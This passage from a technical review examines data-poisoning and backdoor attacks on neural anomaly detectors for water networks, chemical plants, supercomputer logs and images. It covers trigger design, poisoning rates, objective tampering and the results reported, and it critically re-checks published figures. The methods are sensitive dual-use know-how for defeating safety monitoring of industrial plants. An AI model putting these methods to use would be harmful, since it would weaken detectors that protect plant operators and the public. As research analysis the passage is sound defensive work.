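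A running plant also reacts to false readings, and recorded data don't capture that reaction. Kravchik and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Its controllers responded to the poisoned readings by changing other signals, which could set off the detector or shut down the plant too soon. The researchers had to train two extra models, one to predict the plant's response and one to predict shutdowns. With these, they hid four attacks that force a shutdown, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples each. In one attack, the detector still raised 71 alerts, compared with 349 without poisoning, but too late to prevent the shutdown.

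The attacks depended heavily on knowing the detector. Poisoned samples prepared for an autoencoder did not hide the attack from a convolutional network, a different type of neural network, in any of the 70 settings tested. Running two detectors side by side also made poisoning harder. To hide one artificial attack, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against a detector that processed 2 readings at a time, 5 against one that processed 22, and 62 against the pair.

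### Whether the poison hides other anomalies

An attacker who can't predict the exact anomaly would want poison designed for one anomaly to hide others too. Walita and colleagues tested this for the 2021 poisoning attack. They could not match its published performance on the BATADAL water-network data, so they used Kravchik and colleagues' models and SWaT data. They poisoned a separate detector for each of the seven SWaT attacks and tested it on the other six, for 42 pairs in total. The poison completely hid the other attack in 26 pairs, and the detector caught it completely in the other 16.

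The count of 26 pairs probably overstates how well the poison carries over. Twelve of them involve two attacks in which the false level changes slowly, and all the poisoned detectors missed both. Kravchik and colleagues had found that these attacks caused only small errors before any poisoning. Walita and colleagues give no results for a clean detector, so it is unclear how much the poison contributed to the misses. Without those two attacks as test cases, the poison carried over in 14 of 30 pairs.

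Three of the detectors, each poisoned to accept a suddenly raised tank level, missed all six of the other attacks. They seem to have stopped detecting false tank levels in general. A buyer who tested them on a few known attacks would discover this.

### Poisoning a vibration detector with sound

Attackers can also tamper with training data without access to a computer. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, attacked a detector that learns a machine's normal vibrations through a sensor mounted on the machine. Some machines have several normal operating modes, so if the vibrations change markedly during training, the detector treats the change as another mode and trains an additional autoencoder for it. It later scores each input with the autoencoder that reconstructs that input best.

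The researchers glued two cooling fans together and attached a weight to a blade on one, which made it vibrate abnormally at 2.88 Hz. During training they ran only the good fan, but played a tone that made the sensor register a similar false vibration. The detector trained a second autoencoder on the false vibration. When they later switched off the sound and ran the unbalanced fan, the second autoencoder reconstructed its vibrations well and the detector classified them as normal. A detector trained without the sound caught the fault.

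This attacker needs a loudspeaker near the machine during the training period and must know what the fault's vibration looks like. Ino and colleagues demonstrated the attack on one fault and gave no success rate. They assumed that the user never checks the data or the state of the training, but a user who did would find two autoencoders for a machine with only one normal mode. The tone they used was audible. Ultrasound also affected the sensor, but less strongly.

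### Backdoors under continual training

In continual training, a model learns in stages as new data arrive, with safeguards against forgetting what it learned before. *Continual Backdoor Training*, published in June 2026, uses a safeguard called synaptic intelligence, which estimates how important each weight is to earlier tasks and limits changes to the important ones. The attacker controls a few devices that send training data and can also see the model's error on each training sample. Access to these errors is a demanding requirement, since someone who has only taken over a sensor would not normally have it.

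The attacker trains a separate autoencoder to add the trigger so that triggered data move the important weights in the same direction as normal data do. In the experiment, the researchers added the trigger only to normal traffic during training and only to malicious traffic during testing. The altered training samples therefore kept their true labels, which makes this clean-label poisoning.

On traffic without the trigger, the clean model had an F1 score of 0.94. The backdoored models scored 0.87 when 5% of the normal training samples carried the trigger, 0.88 at 10%, 0.91 at 15% and 0.93 at 20%. (The last figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 0.91.) In Gu and colleagues' experiments with digits, by contrast, errors on clean images increased with the share of poisoned samples. The paper attributes the preserved performance to its trigger generator, but this does not explain why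 the score fell most at the lowest poisoning rate. At 20%, a buyer would see almost no loss of performance, but the trigger would be in a fifth of the normal samples, where an auditor could find it.

The F1 score at 20% was about 0.7 on malicious traffic with the trigger. If that score refers to the malicious class, recall was at least 54%, so fewer than half of the triggered attacks escaped detection. The paper gives no score for the clean model on the same traffic, so it is unknown how many of the missed attacks were due to the backdoor.

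The paper also argues that continual training strengthens backdoors. A system that stores old samples and replays them to avoid forgetting will repeatedly train on the poisoned ones, and a safeguard that limits changes to important weights may preserve those that carry the backdoor. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the experiments do not include further training on clean data, so they do not show how long this backdoor would last. Small connected devices rarely keep all their past data, so an operator who later suspects a backdoor may no longer have the records that caused it.

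## Triggers in detectors that reconstruct their input

In the toy water monitor, adding clean-water samples with the flag to the training data did not hide pollution, because the detector learned only that the flag was normal. Walita and colleagues tried a similar attack on an autoencoder that monitors a water-distribution network. Their poisoned samples combine normal sensor readings with a trigger and contain none of the anomalies the trigger should later hide. Unlike in Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning, the attacker therefore doesn't have to predict an anomaly's readings.

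### The water network

The data come from BATADAL, a competition that Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*. Seven teams tried to detect attacks on C-Town, a simulated water network with 429 pipes, seven tanks and 11 pumps, modelled on a real one. Industrial computers called controllers switch the pumps and valves and report to a central system, which supplies the detector with data.

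Each record holds 43 readings: seven tank levels, 12 pressures, 12 flows, and the on/off states of 11 pumps and one valve. None measures water quality, and all 14 attacks concern the movement of water. In one attack, a controller receives a false tank level of 0.5 metres, so it keeps two pumps running for 60 hours, and the tank overflows at 6.5 metres.

The organisers had disguised some of the attacks by altering readings. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) re-created the attacks without the disguise, with one record every 15 minutes. Walita and colleagues attacked the same type of detector on data with the same interval. They had 48,107 normal records for training and 28,514 for testing, and 3,596 of the test records fell within an attack.

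### How the detector scores a record

The detector is an open-source autoencoder. Its developers, Taormina and Galelli, write in *AutoEncoders for Event Detection (AEED)* that it works by finding inconsistencies in the physical relationships between readings. For example, when a pump is on, its flow meter should register flow. If a record's readings are inconsistent, the network reconstructs it poorly.

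If x₁ to x₄₃ are the readings and y₁ to y₄₃ the rebuilt values, the anomaly score is the average squared error:

s = [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₄₃ − y₄₃)²] / 43.

The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the scores on the training data, so one in 200 training records scores above it. To reduce false alarms, Erba and colleagues averaged the score over three records, or 45 minutes, before comparing it with the threshold. A trigger in only one record would have little effect on such a detector.

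Suppose every reading lies between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.004. The squared errors across the 43 readings can add up to 0.172 before the detector raises an alarm. During an anomaly, the network rebuilds a tank level of 0.9 as 0.5 and a flow of 0.8 as 0.5, and rebuilds everything else perfectly. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.09, so the score is 0.25/43 = 0.0058 and the detector raises an alarm.

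If the attacker also falsifies the pump and valve states to show a combination that never occurs in normal operation, a clean network may rebuild two of the states as 0 instead of 1. This adds 2 to the sum and raises the score to 0.052, 13 times the threshold. Without poisoning, the false states would therefore make this anomaly far easier to detect.

### What the poisoned samples change

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error over all training records. If 5% of those records contain the unused combination, the network can reduce that error by learning to rebuild the combination. In the example, the two states then add nothing to the sum, and the score falls back to 0.0058, which still exceeds the threshold. The anomaly passes only if the trigger also leads the network to rebuild the tank level and the flow more accurately.

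Walita and colleagues did not investigate why this might happen, but the makeup of the poisoned records may explain it. They pair one fixed combination of states with sensor readings from many different moments, when tanks were full or empty and pumps were running or idle, so the states in those records are unrelated to the levels and flows. The network may therefore learn to ignore the usual relationships when the combination appears and to copy the sensor readings more directly, including unusual ones.

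The trigger also overwrites evidence of the anomaly. For example, if a pump is running while its tank is full, part of the reconstruction error may come from the pump's state. The trigger replaces that state with one that the poisoned network reconstructs well.

Poisoning can also raise the threshold. If the poisoned records have the largest errors in the training set and make up more than 0.5% of it, the 99.5th percentile falls among them. In one of Walita and colleagues' experiments, the detector trained with 2% poisoned records had a threshold of 0.01, more than twice that of the detectors trained with a larger share. Perhaps the network saw too few poisoned records to learn to rebuild them well. A higher threshold hides anomalies whether or not they carry the trigger, so this effect is general damage to the detector rather than a backdoor.

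### Choosing a trigger

Walita and colleagues first tried sensor triggers, setting some randomly chosen readings to values not far outside the normal range. An attacker has many such values to choose from, and the results were weak.

They then used the 12 on/off states, which allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Only 88 of these occur in the training data, which covers a long period of normal operation. Any of the other 4,008 can serve as a trigger without appearing by accident. Using the on/off states also leaves the sensor readings free for other manipulation. A real network, where staff sometimes operate pumps by hand, would probably use more combinations than this simulation.

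An unused combination of states can be easy to spot because the trigger changes the states but not the flows. For example, a record may show a pump as off while water is still flowing through it. Taormina and colleagues concluded from the competition that checking data for consistency should expose the simplest attacks, and such a check might also expose this trigger. Walita and colleagues discuss countermeasures designed for image classifiers but tested none. The poisoned samples are not quite clean-label, since their sensor readings are genuine but the plant was never in the state they describe.

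### Four ways to poison the training data

In the standard variant of the attack, the attacker copies some training records, writes a randomly chosen unused combination of states into the copies, and adds them to the training set. The same sensor readings then appear twice, with different states. Walita and colleagues thought this might confuse the network, so in their improved variant the attacker writes the combination into existing records, which also keeps the dataset at its original size.

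The combined variant also alters existing records but chooses the combination more carefully, using two evasion methods that Erba and colleagues had developed. One method queries the detector repeatedly to find values that lower its error. The other works without access to the detector and uses the attacker's own autoencoder to make anomalous readings look normal. Walita and colleagues took 21 unused combinations from the querying method and 30 from the autoencoder.

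In the constrained variant, the attacker can falsify only the three or four states that a single controller manages.

### Results on easily detected records

Walita and colleagues trained detectors on data with 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% poisoned records. To compare them, they took attack records from BATADAL's first test set and added the trigger to each one. They give the number of records as both 1,000 and 2,000, but the first test set contains only 1,968 attack records. Without the trigger, the clean autoencoder caught 99.9% of the selected records. Since its average recall over all 14 attacks is only 0.58, almost all the selected records must be easy to detect.

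The table shows each detector's recall on the triggered records. Lower values are better for the attacker. The last row gives the range across ten training runs with different random seeds.

| Poisoned records | Sensor trigger | Standard | Improved | Combined | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.817 | 0.627 | 0.747 | 0.455 | 0.774 |
| 5% | 0.770 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.303 | 0.745 |
| 10% | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.495 | 0.364 | 0.749 |
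| 20% | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.368 | 0.721 |
| Ten seeds | 0.704–0.763 | 0.492–0.654 | 0.538–0.615 | 0.443–0.552 | 0.646–0.692 |

Adding more poison did not reliably improve the attack. The improved variant worked best at 10% and much worse at 20%, while the standard and combined variants worked best at 5%. Random variation may explain some of these differences, since recall also varied considerably between seeds.

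The best result, a recall of 0.303, is far better for the attacker than any of the ten repeated runs. One reason is that Walita and colleagues' published code tests all 51 combinations on this same test set and prints the best result. An attacker who had to choose a combination without such a test would do worse on average.

Selection does not explain the whole gap. The 30 combinations from the autoencoder averaged a recall of 0.38 and the 21 from the querying method averaged 0.36, both also below the ten-seed range. The original seed therefore seems to have been lucky for the attacker, so the ten-seed range is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Within that range, the detector still misses about half of the records that a clean one would almost always catch.

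### Results on all 14 attacks

Walita and colleagues also added the trigger to every record of the 14 BATADAL attacks. Without the trigger, the clean detector's mean recall was 0.58. With the trigger, the backdoored detectors' mean recall was 0.52 for the constrained variant, 0.48 for the improved, 0.45 for the standard and 0.19 for the combined. The table breaks down the result for the combined variant.

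| Attacks | Clean detector, no trigger | Combined variant, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 13, 14 | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| 6, 7 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 5, 9, 12 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| 10, 11 | 0.32 to 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 3, 4 | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.13 |

Attacks 1, 2, 13 and 14 account for two-thirds of the total fall in recall. The clean detector caught almost every record of these attacks and the backdoored one missed most of those records, so these attacks are the strongest evidence that the method works. The "perfect" concealment reported in the paper's abstract applies to attacks 10 and 11, but the clean detector already missed about two-thirds of their records.

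Attacks 6 and 7 remained almost as visible as before, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method transfers universally to new anomalies. Still, the trigger can hide many anomalies that the attacker did not know about in advance.

The mean of 0.19 also makes the attacks look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice. Walita and colleagues report the best result they observed for each attack, along with the poisoning rate that produced it. The mean can therefore combine results from several detectors, but a real operator would run only one.

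### Two test sets in one abstract

The abstract reports an average recall of 0.19 and a reduction in recall of 0.477, but these figures come from different tests. The 0.19 is the mean over the 14 attacks, where recall fell by 0.39, from 0.58. The 0.477 comes from the easily detected records and is the difference between the clean detector's recall of 0.999 and the combined variant's average of 0.522, apparently taken over the ten seeds. Adding the two figures therefore does not give the clean detector's recall on either test.

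### How much the trigger contributes

On the ordinary BATADAL test data, which contain no triggers, the clean detector had a recall of 0.597. Recall was 0.460 to 0.480 for the detectors with actuator triggers, 0.552 for the one with a sensor trigger, and 0.465 for the combined variant. The combined variant therefore missed roughly 475 of the attack records that the clean detector caught, or more than a fifth of them.

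Walita and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the backdoor does not affect performance dramatically, because accuracy, the share of records classified correctly, fell by less than two percentage points. But only about one record in eight belongs to an attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would still have an accuracy of 87%. A buyer who compared the backdoored detector's recall with a clean detector's would notice the drop.

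The loss also affects the attack's results, because a detector that has become worse in general misses more triggered anomalies too. The table compares each detector's recall on ordinary test data with its mean recall on the 14 triggered attacks.

| Detector | Recall without trigger | Mean recall with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.597 | not measured |
| Standard | 0.460 | 0.45 |
| Improved | 0.467 | 0.48 |
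| Combined | 0.465 | 0.19 |
| Constrained | 0.480 | 0.52 |

The comparison is rough, since the right-hand column averages over attacks and may include detectors with different poisoning rates. But on average, the standard, improved and constrained variants seem to have missed about as many anomalies without the trigger as with it. Only the combined variant shows a clear effect of the trigger, and about a third of its fall from 0.58 to 0.19 seems to come from general damage to the detector rather than from the trigger.

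Other research confirms that foreign records in the training data can weaken a detector without any trigger. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) contaminated the training data of 11 detectors for SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. Attack records included as normal data did the most damage, while slight noise in normal records did little. The two autoencoders ranked between the most and least robust detectors. Ozbek and colleagues set the thresholds on separate, uncontaminated data, so the contamination could not raise them. Repeating Walita and colleagues' experiment with thresholds set this way would show how much of the general damage comes from a higher threshold.

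### The missing test

The clean detector never received the trigger, so the effect of the combined variant's trigger may not be due to the backdoor. The trigger overwrites 12 of the 43 readings, which could change any detector's score. Erba and colleagues found that altering 10 or 15 readings could move an unpoisoned autoencoder's recall from 0.60 to anywhere between 0.22 and 0.90, depending on how they chose the new values.

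The combined variant takes its combinations from the two methods that produced low recall in those tests. Its trigger might therefore hide some anomalies even from a clean detector, in which case part of its success would be evasion that required no poisoning. One reason to doubt this is that Erba and colleagues' methods could alter sensor readings as well as states and choose new values for each record, whereas the trigger is one fixed combination of states. Another is that a combination a clean network has never seen may increase its error, as in the worked example. The backdoor would then have a larger effect than the published comparison suggests.

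Running the clean autoencoder on the same triggered records would distinguish between these possibilities. It would require no new training.

### What the attacker has to control

To falsify all 12 states, the attacker needs access to several controllers or to the connection between the central system and the detector. Someone who has broken into a single pumping station has neither, so the constrained variant tests that situation more realistically.

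Walita and colleagues tried it on three controllers:

- One manages three pumps, and normal operation uses every combination of their states except all three on. With this as the trigger, the best recall on the easily detected records was 0.666.
- Another manages three pumps and a valve, with ten unused combinations. The paper's text gives a best recall of 0.663, but its table gives 0.721 for the same combination and poisoning rate.
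- The last manages four pumps, with 12 unused combinations, and the best recall was 0.723.

The constrained variant reduced mean recall on the 14 attacks only from 0.58 to 0.52. Two attacks became slightly easier to detect, with recall rising from 0.15 to 0.18 and from 0.18 to 0.22. An attacker with one controller therefore gained very little, and the general damage to the detector could account for all of that gain.

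The computing time a backdoor saves over evasion hardly matters in this network. Preparing the combined variant took 129 seconds, less than half as long as Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning. Evasion by querying would take more than 129 seconds in total after about 57 records, and evasion with an autoencoder after about 57,000, or 20 months of readings. With either method, however, an attacker has 15 minutes to alter each record. The saving could matter in a plant that records many readings per second.

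### A trigger that resembles plant behaviour

Kim and colleagues wanted a trigger that would look like a natural condition of the plant, because a strange combination of pump states might make an operator suspicious. They started from physical invariants, relationships that always hold while a plant is working properly, and chose one for the trigger to break. In their experiment on SWaT, the trigger was a mismatch between two flow meters.

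The trigger is a condition on the relationship between readings, not a fixed pattern. It is active for every input x with g(x) ≥ γ, where g measures that relationship and γ is a threshold the attacker sets. Many different records can satisfy the condition, so searching for one repeated set of values would not find the trigger. However, the attacker has to understand the plant well enough to keep its other readings plausible.

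Kim and colleagues' experiment addresses the same problem as Walita and colleagues' work, but its detector is a hidden Markov model rather than an autoencoder. The model treats the plant as moving between a few operating modes that nobody observes directly, and it estimates how likely the plant is to be in each mode and to switch to another. In this version, a neural network estimates the probability of each of five modes from the readings. The model does not reconstruct its input, so it has no reconstruction error. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they turn these probabilities into a verdict of normal or anomalous.

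The success rate of 68.5% is therefore not evidence that triggers of this kind work on autoencoders. The detector's clean performance also dropped, although Kim and colleagues say that it performs normally. Recall fell from 0.950 to 0.866, so the detector missed 13% of anomalies instead of 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.979 to 0.922.

It is also unclear which data they used. They say they used only data from normal operation, to exclude the influence of other attacks, but then describe 449,919 samples collected during various attacks. According to *SRLR* (2025), a paper on recovering the control logic of industrial plants, that is the size of SWaT's attack-period dataset, in which about 12% of the samples come from attacks. Ozbek and colleagues report the same total, with 54,621 attack samples.

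If Kim and colleagues altered samples from all parts of that dataset, most of the triggered samples began as normal records and some as real attacks, and the success rate combines the two. Separate rates would be more informative, because getting a detector to accept an otherwise normal record with mismatched flows is much easier than getting it to miss an attack on the plant.

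## Triggers in detectors that measure distance from normal data

In the water-network experiments, the attacker could alter an autoencoder's training data but not the way it learned. In two backdoor attacks on distance-based detectors, one on computer logs and one on images, the attacker is a company that trains the model for a customer and can change the training objective as well as the data. The image experiments also include detectors trained in the ordinary way on tampered data, which shows how much the attack depends on changing the objective.

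### Deep SVDD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD. It trains a network φ to place normal inputs as close as possible to a fixed point c in its latent space. For training inputs x₁ to xₙ, training minimises

(1/n) × [‖φ(x₁) − c‖² + … + ‖φ(xₙ) − c‖²] + (λ/2)‖W‖².

Here ‖φ(x) − c‖ is the distance from an input's representation to the centre, and W stands for the network's weights. The last term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. After training, the anomaly score is the squared distance

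s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

To map many different normal inputs close to one point, the network has to respond to the features they share and ignore those that vary. Anomalies lack some of the shared features, so the network usually maps them farther from that point.

If the centre could move, training could minimise this objective by setting all the network's weights to zero, so that every input maps to the same point, and moving the centre there. Every distance would be zero, and the detector would never raise an alarm. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. To prevent it, they fix the centre before minimising this objective, at the network's average output in a first pass over training data. They also leave out the constants that network layers usually add to their outputs, since these too make it easy to produce the same output for every input. A backdoor in such a detector amounts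 to a partial collapse, in which inputs with the trigger land near the centre whatever else they contain.

The trained detector consists only of weights, a centre and a threshold. Unlike the toy water monitor, it stores no training records, so nobody can find a poisoned sample by inspecting it.

### DeepSAD

Sometimes an expert has checked a few examples and labelled them as normal or anomalous. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended Deep SVDD to use such labels. Their method, DeepSAD, has n unlabelled inputs xᵢ, which it treats as mostly normal, and m labelled inputs zⱼ. The label yⱼ is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly. Training minimises

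[1/(n + m)] × Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + [η/(n + m)] × Σⱼ (‖φ(zⱼ) − c‖²)^yⱼ + (λ/2)‖W‖².

The number η sets how much the labelled inputs count. For a labelled normal input, the exponent of +1 leaves the squared distance unchanged, so training pulls the input towards the centre like the rest. For a labelled anomaly, the exponent of −1 inverts the squared distance. An anomaly at a distance of 0.5 adds 1/0.25 = 4 to the sum, one at a distance of 2 adds 0.25, and one at a distance of 4 adds about 0.06. Training therefore pushes labelled anomalies outwards, strongly when close to the centre and hardly at all when far away.

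Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance instead of inverting it. The loss could then fall without limit as the network pushed anomalies farther out, and training diverged. Their objective doesn't require the anomalies to resemble one another, but the image attack adds this requirement.

### What ordinary training gains from a backdoor

A calculation suggests why marked normal data may not be enough to create a backdoor. Suppose a detector scores pictures by their squared distance from a centre and flags scores above 4. Pictures of intact parts lie 0.2 from the centre and score 0.04, while a picture of a cracked part lies 3 away and scores 9. An attacker adds a white square to some of the normal training pictures. At first the square shifts any picture by 0.5, at right angles to its original offset from the centre, so the marked normal pictures score 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.

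If the network stops responding to the square, the score of each of those pictures falls by 0.25, back to 0.04. The cracked part with the square still scores 9, so there is no backdoor. The attacker needs the square to suppress the network's response to everything else in the picture, which would put every marked picture at the centre and give the cracked part a score of 0. But this lowers the score of each marked training picture by only another 0.04, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce it.

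The extra reduction in loss grows with the variety of the normal data. If intact parts varied enough to lie 1.0 from the centre, suppressing the rest of the picture would lower the loss by 1.0 for each marked part. The calculation leaves out most of how networks learn, but it suggests two strategies for an attacker, both of which Cheng and Yuan used: making the poisoned samples vary more, and adding terms to the objective that reward the backdoor directly.

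### A trigger in supercomputer logs

Cheng and Yuan attacked detectors that read sequences of 40 log entries from two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Thunderbird. They picked 50 normal sequences as a base and chose six positions as placeholders. They made 200 variants of each base sequence by filling those positions with randomly chosen normal entries and leaving the other 34 entries unchanged. These 10,000 variants made up a tenth of the training set.

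Every variant is normal, so the poisoning is clean-label. The network has to respond to the 34 fixed entries, which are the trigger, and ignore the six that vary in order to place all 200 variants of one sequence near the centre. When the detector is in use, the attacker reproduces one of the base sequences and puts abnormal entries in the placeholders.

Unlike the toy water monitor, a neural network can learn to ignore part of its input. Training on normal entries in that part does not guarantee that the network will also ignore abnormal ones there. But the poisoned samples at least vary the part of the input where the anomaly will later appear, which the white square on a picture does not do.

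The attack is awkward to carry out. The attacker has to produce 34 particular log entries in the right order, with only the abnormal entries in between, on a machine where other programs also write to the log. If the detector cuts the log into blocks of 40, the sequence must also start at the beginning of a block. Cheng and Yuan faced neither problem because they inserted abnormal entries into recorded sequences. They suggest, however, that having several placeholders suits real intrusions, which usually take a series of actions.

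### Two additions to the objective

Cheng and Yuan expected the tampered data alone to be unreliable, so they changed the objective to

L′ = L + αC − βM,

where L is the original Deep SVDD objective and α and β set the strength of the additions. Both were 0.5 in the main experiments.

The term C is the distance between the average position of the variants and the centre of the ordinary normal sequences. A sequence near the centre can contain more abnormal entries before it leaves the sphere than one near the edge can. C is a weak constraint by itself, because variants at −3 and +3 on a line through the centre have an average position of 0, which makes C zero. It works together with the original objective, which pulls each variant towards the centre separately.

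M estimates the mutual information between the representations of a variant and its base sequence, which is how much one reveals about the other. Cheng and Yuan estimate it with a small extra network that takes two representations and learns to tell whether they come from a variant and its own base sequence or from a mismatched pair. Because M has a minus sign in L′, minimising L′ increases M, so the main network learns to keep each variant recognisably close to its base. This is intended to keep a sequence with abnormal entries in the same places close to the base too.

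Cheng and Yuan plotted the latent space for BlueGene/L and found that the centre term alone moved the variants inwards, the mutual-information term alone tied them to their base sequences, and only the two together did both. They do not report results for a detector trained on the tampered data with both terms switched off, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the altered objective.

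### Results on the logs

Cheng and Yuan attacked Deep SVDD and OC4Seq, which applies the same idea to whole sequences and to shorter stretches within them. The results for Deep SVDD on Thunderbird appeared earlier. For the other three combinations of detector and dataset, the table gives the percentage of sequences with abnormal entries that the clean detector and then the backdoored detector classified as normal.

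| Abnormal entries | Deep SVDD, BlueGene/L | OC4Seq, BlueGene/L | OC4Seq, Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.47 / 98.58 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 80.17 / 94.67 |
| 2 | 98.79 / 98.32 | 100.00 / 99.99 | 41.82 / 91.87 |
| 3 | 96.67 / 97.98 | 98.00 / 99.77 | 5.05 / 84.57 |
| 4 | 91.92 / 97.29 | 98.00 / 98.89 | 0.34 / 66.84 |
| 5 | 75.83 / 94.29 | 98.00 / 95.02 | 0.00 / 35.49 |
| 6 | 40.86 / 86.95 | 32.65 / 82.41 | 0.00 / 11.48 |

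On BlueGene/L, clean detectors missed most sequences with up to five abnormal entries, so an attacker would have gained little from a backdoor. With five, the backdoored OC4Seq detector caught slightly more of them than the clean one. The backdoor began to help the attacker at six entries, where the advantage was 46 percentage points for Deep SVDD and 50 for OC4Seq.

On Thunderbird, the clean OC4Seq detector caught almost every sequence with three abnormal entries, while the backdoored one missed 85% of them, the largest difference in any of the experiments. But the backdoored detector caught nearly 90% of sequences with six abnormal entries. Cheng and Yuan's conclusion that backdoored models keep a high attack success rate with several abnormal entries therefore does not hold for OC4Seq on Thunderbird.

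All these tests used the 50 base sequences. The clean OC4Seq detector's repeated 98.00% on BlueGene/L is exactly 49 of 50, which suggests that it classified all versions of a base sequence the same way. The 10,000 test sequences are therefore probably far from 10,000 independent trials. The latent-space plot, however, used 5,000 randomly selected normal sequences, and the versions with abnormal entries also lay near the centre. The model may therefore have learned to ignore the six positions in other sequences too, but there is no success rate for sequences outside the 50.

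### The cost to ordinary detection

For three of the four backdoored detectors, recall on ordinary anomalies was at most 0.8 percentage points lower than for their clean counterparts. The fourth, OC4Seq on Thunderbird, fell from 82.8% to 70.6%, catching 353 of the 500 anomalies in the ordinary test set instead of 414.

The backdoored detector's precision rose from 82.5% to 91.5%, which means about 33 false alarms instead of 88. It had become more lenient in general, which a customer might welcome at first. This leniency could have helped some triggered sequences pass, but it can't explain most of the result, since recall fell by 12 points while the share of sequences with three abnormal entries that passed rose by almost 80 points.

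In Cheng and Yuan's scenario, the customer has a private set of test data. If the customer compared this detector's recall with that of an independently trained detector, they would have grounds to reject this one. The other three detectors would probably pass such a comparison.

### White squares on images

Cheng and Yuan, with Depeng Xu, applied the approach to images in *BadSAD*, an attack on DeepSAD. The trigger is a small white square in each of the image's four corners. They added it only to normal images, so this poisoning is also clean-label. They say they added the trigger to a small share of images but give no figure.

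The researchers used three standard image collections, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They treated one class at a time as normal and the other nine as anomalous, which gave ten detectors per collection. They trained each detector on the marked images plus 4,000 unlabelled normal images, 500 labelled normal images and 500 labelled anomalies.

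Unlike Deep SVDD, DeepSAD pushes known anomalies outwards, so a trigger that moves an anomaly inwards may still leave it outside the sphere. But the labelled anomalies also help the attacker by providing examples to contrast with the marked images.

The first added term, which the researchers call alignment, compares directions in the latent space. The cosine of the angle between two representations is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The term is

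max{cos(normal, anomaly) − cos(normal, marked) + 2, 0}.

The alignment term falls as the feature vectors of marked images turn towards those of normal images and the vectors of anomalies turn away. No anomaly carries the white squares during training, so the squares are the easiest feature for telling marked images from anomalies. The term therefore probably strengthens the network's response to the squares, whereas ordinary training would have weakened it.

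The researchers wanted anomalies to end up far from normal images but not too far. The term as written doesn't achieve this. The difference between two cosines is never less than −2, so with a margin of 2 the term reaches zero only when anomalies point in exactly the opposite direction from normal images and marked images point in exactly the same direction as normal ones. Until then, the term keeps pushing the images toward those directions. In addition, DeepSAD's score depends on distance, which an angle doesn't limit.

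Any such limit has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the other addition, concentration. Concentration is the average squared distance of the marked images from their own centre, plus the same average for the labelled anomalies around theirs. It draws each group into a tight cluster. Clustering the anomalies contradicts the design of DeepSAD, in which known anomalies should spread out because future ones may look quite different. But clustering may help a trigger, since one learned shift can then move many anomalies into the sphere.

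Plots for MNIST are consistent with this account. Without the additions, the squares did not move the anomalies. Alignment alone moved the marked anomalies towards the centre but scattered the normal images. Concentration alone produced neat clusters that remained apart. With both, the marked anomalies landed among the normal images.

### How much the data contributed

The table gives each collection's average attack success rate over the ten detectors. The clean detectors received the same marked anomalies as the others, a baseline that Walita and colleagues' water-network experiment lacked. The last column shows results for detectors trained in the ordinary way on marked anomalies falsely labeled "normal", as in the BadNets attack.

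| Collection | Clean detector | Marked normal images, ordinary training | Marked normal images, altered objective | Marked anomalies labelled normal, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00% | 4.28% | 97.10% | 84.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.28% | 18.52% | 92.86% | 80.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.56% | 54.62% | 86.74% | 71.02% |

On MNIST, a clean-label attacker who could add marked normal digits to the training set but not influence the training itself would have hidden only about one anomaly in 23. Control of the training objective accounts for nearly all the rest of the full attack's success. On Fashion-MNIST, the full attack exceeds the clean baseline by 91 points, and the tampered data account for 16 of them.

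On CIFAR-10 the data had a much larger effect than on MNIST, raising the success rate by 28 points, and the altered objective added another 32. When deer were the normal class, ordinary training raised the rate from 13.4% to 66.0%, while the AUC fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. Photographs of deer vary far more than handwritten zeros, so ordinary training may gain more from letting the squares override everything else. This explanation fits the calculation with the cracked part but has not been tested. The MNIST result clearly doesn't hold for every kind of picture.

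Outside images, the clean-label attack in *PCAP-Backdoor* is another exception, and its effect varied little when the researchers tested traffic from different devices.

The last column shows that an attacker who can falsify labels doesn't need to control the training. Mislabelled anomalies hid 71% to 85% of the marked anomalies with DeepSAD's own objective. Training on marked anomalies labelled as normal directly trains the network to treat marked anomalies as normal, while training on marked normal images does so only by chance. False labels are therefore far more useful to an attacker who doesn't control the training, provided that nobody looks at the images, because a handwritten seven among the normal zeros is easy to see.

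### Clean performance on CIFAR-10

Altering the objective also affected performance on images without the trigger, which the researchers measured by AUC.

| Collection | Clean detector | Marked normal images, ordinary training | Marked normal images, altered objective | Marked anomalies labelled normal, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.962 | 0.985 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 | 0.942 |
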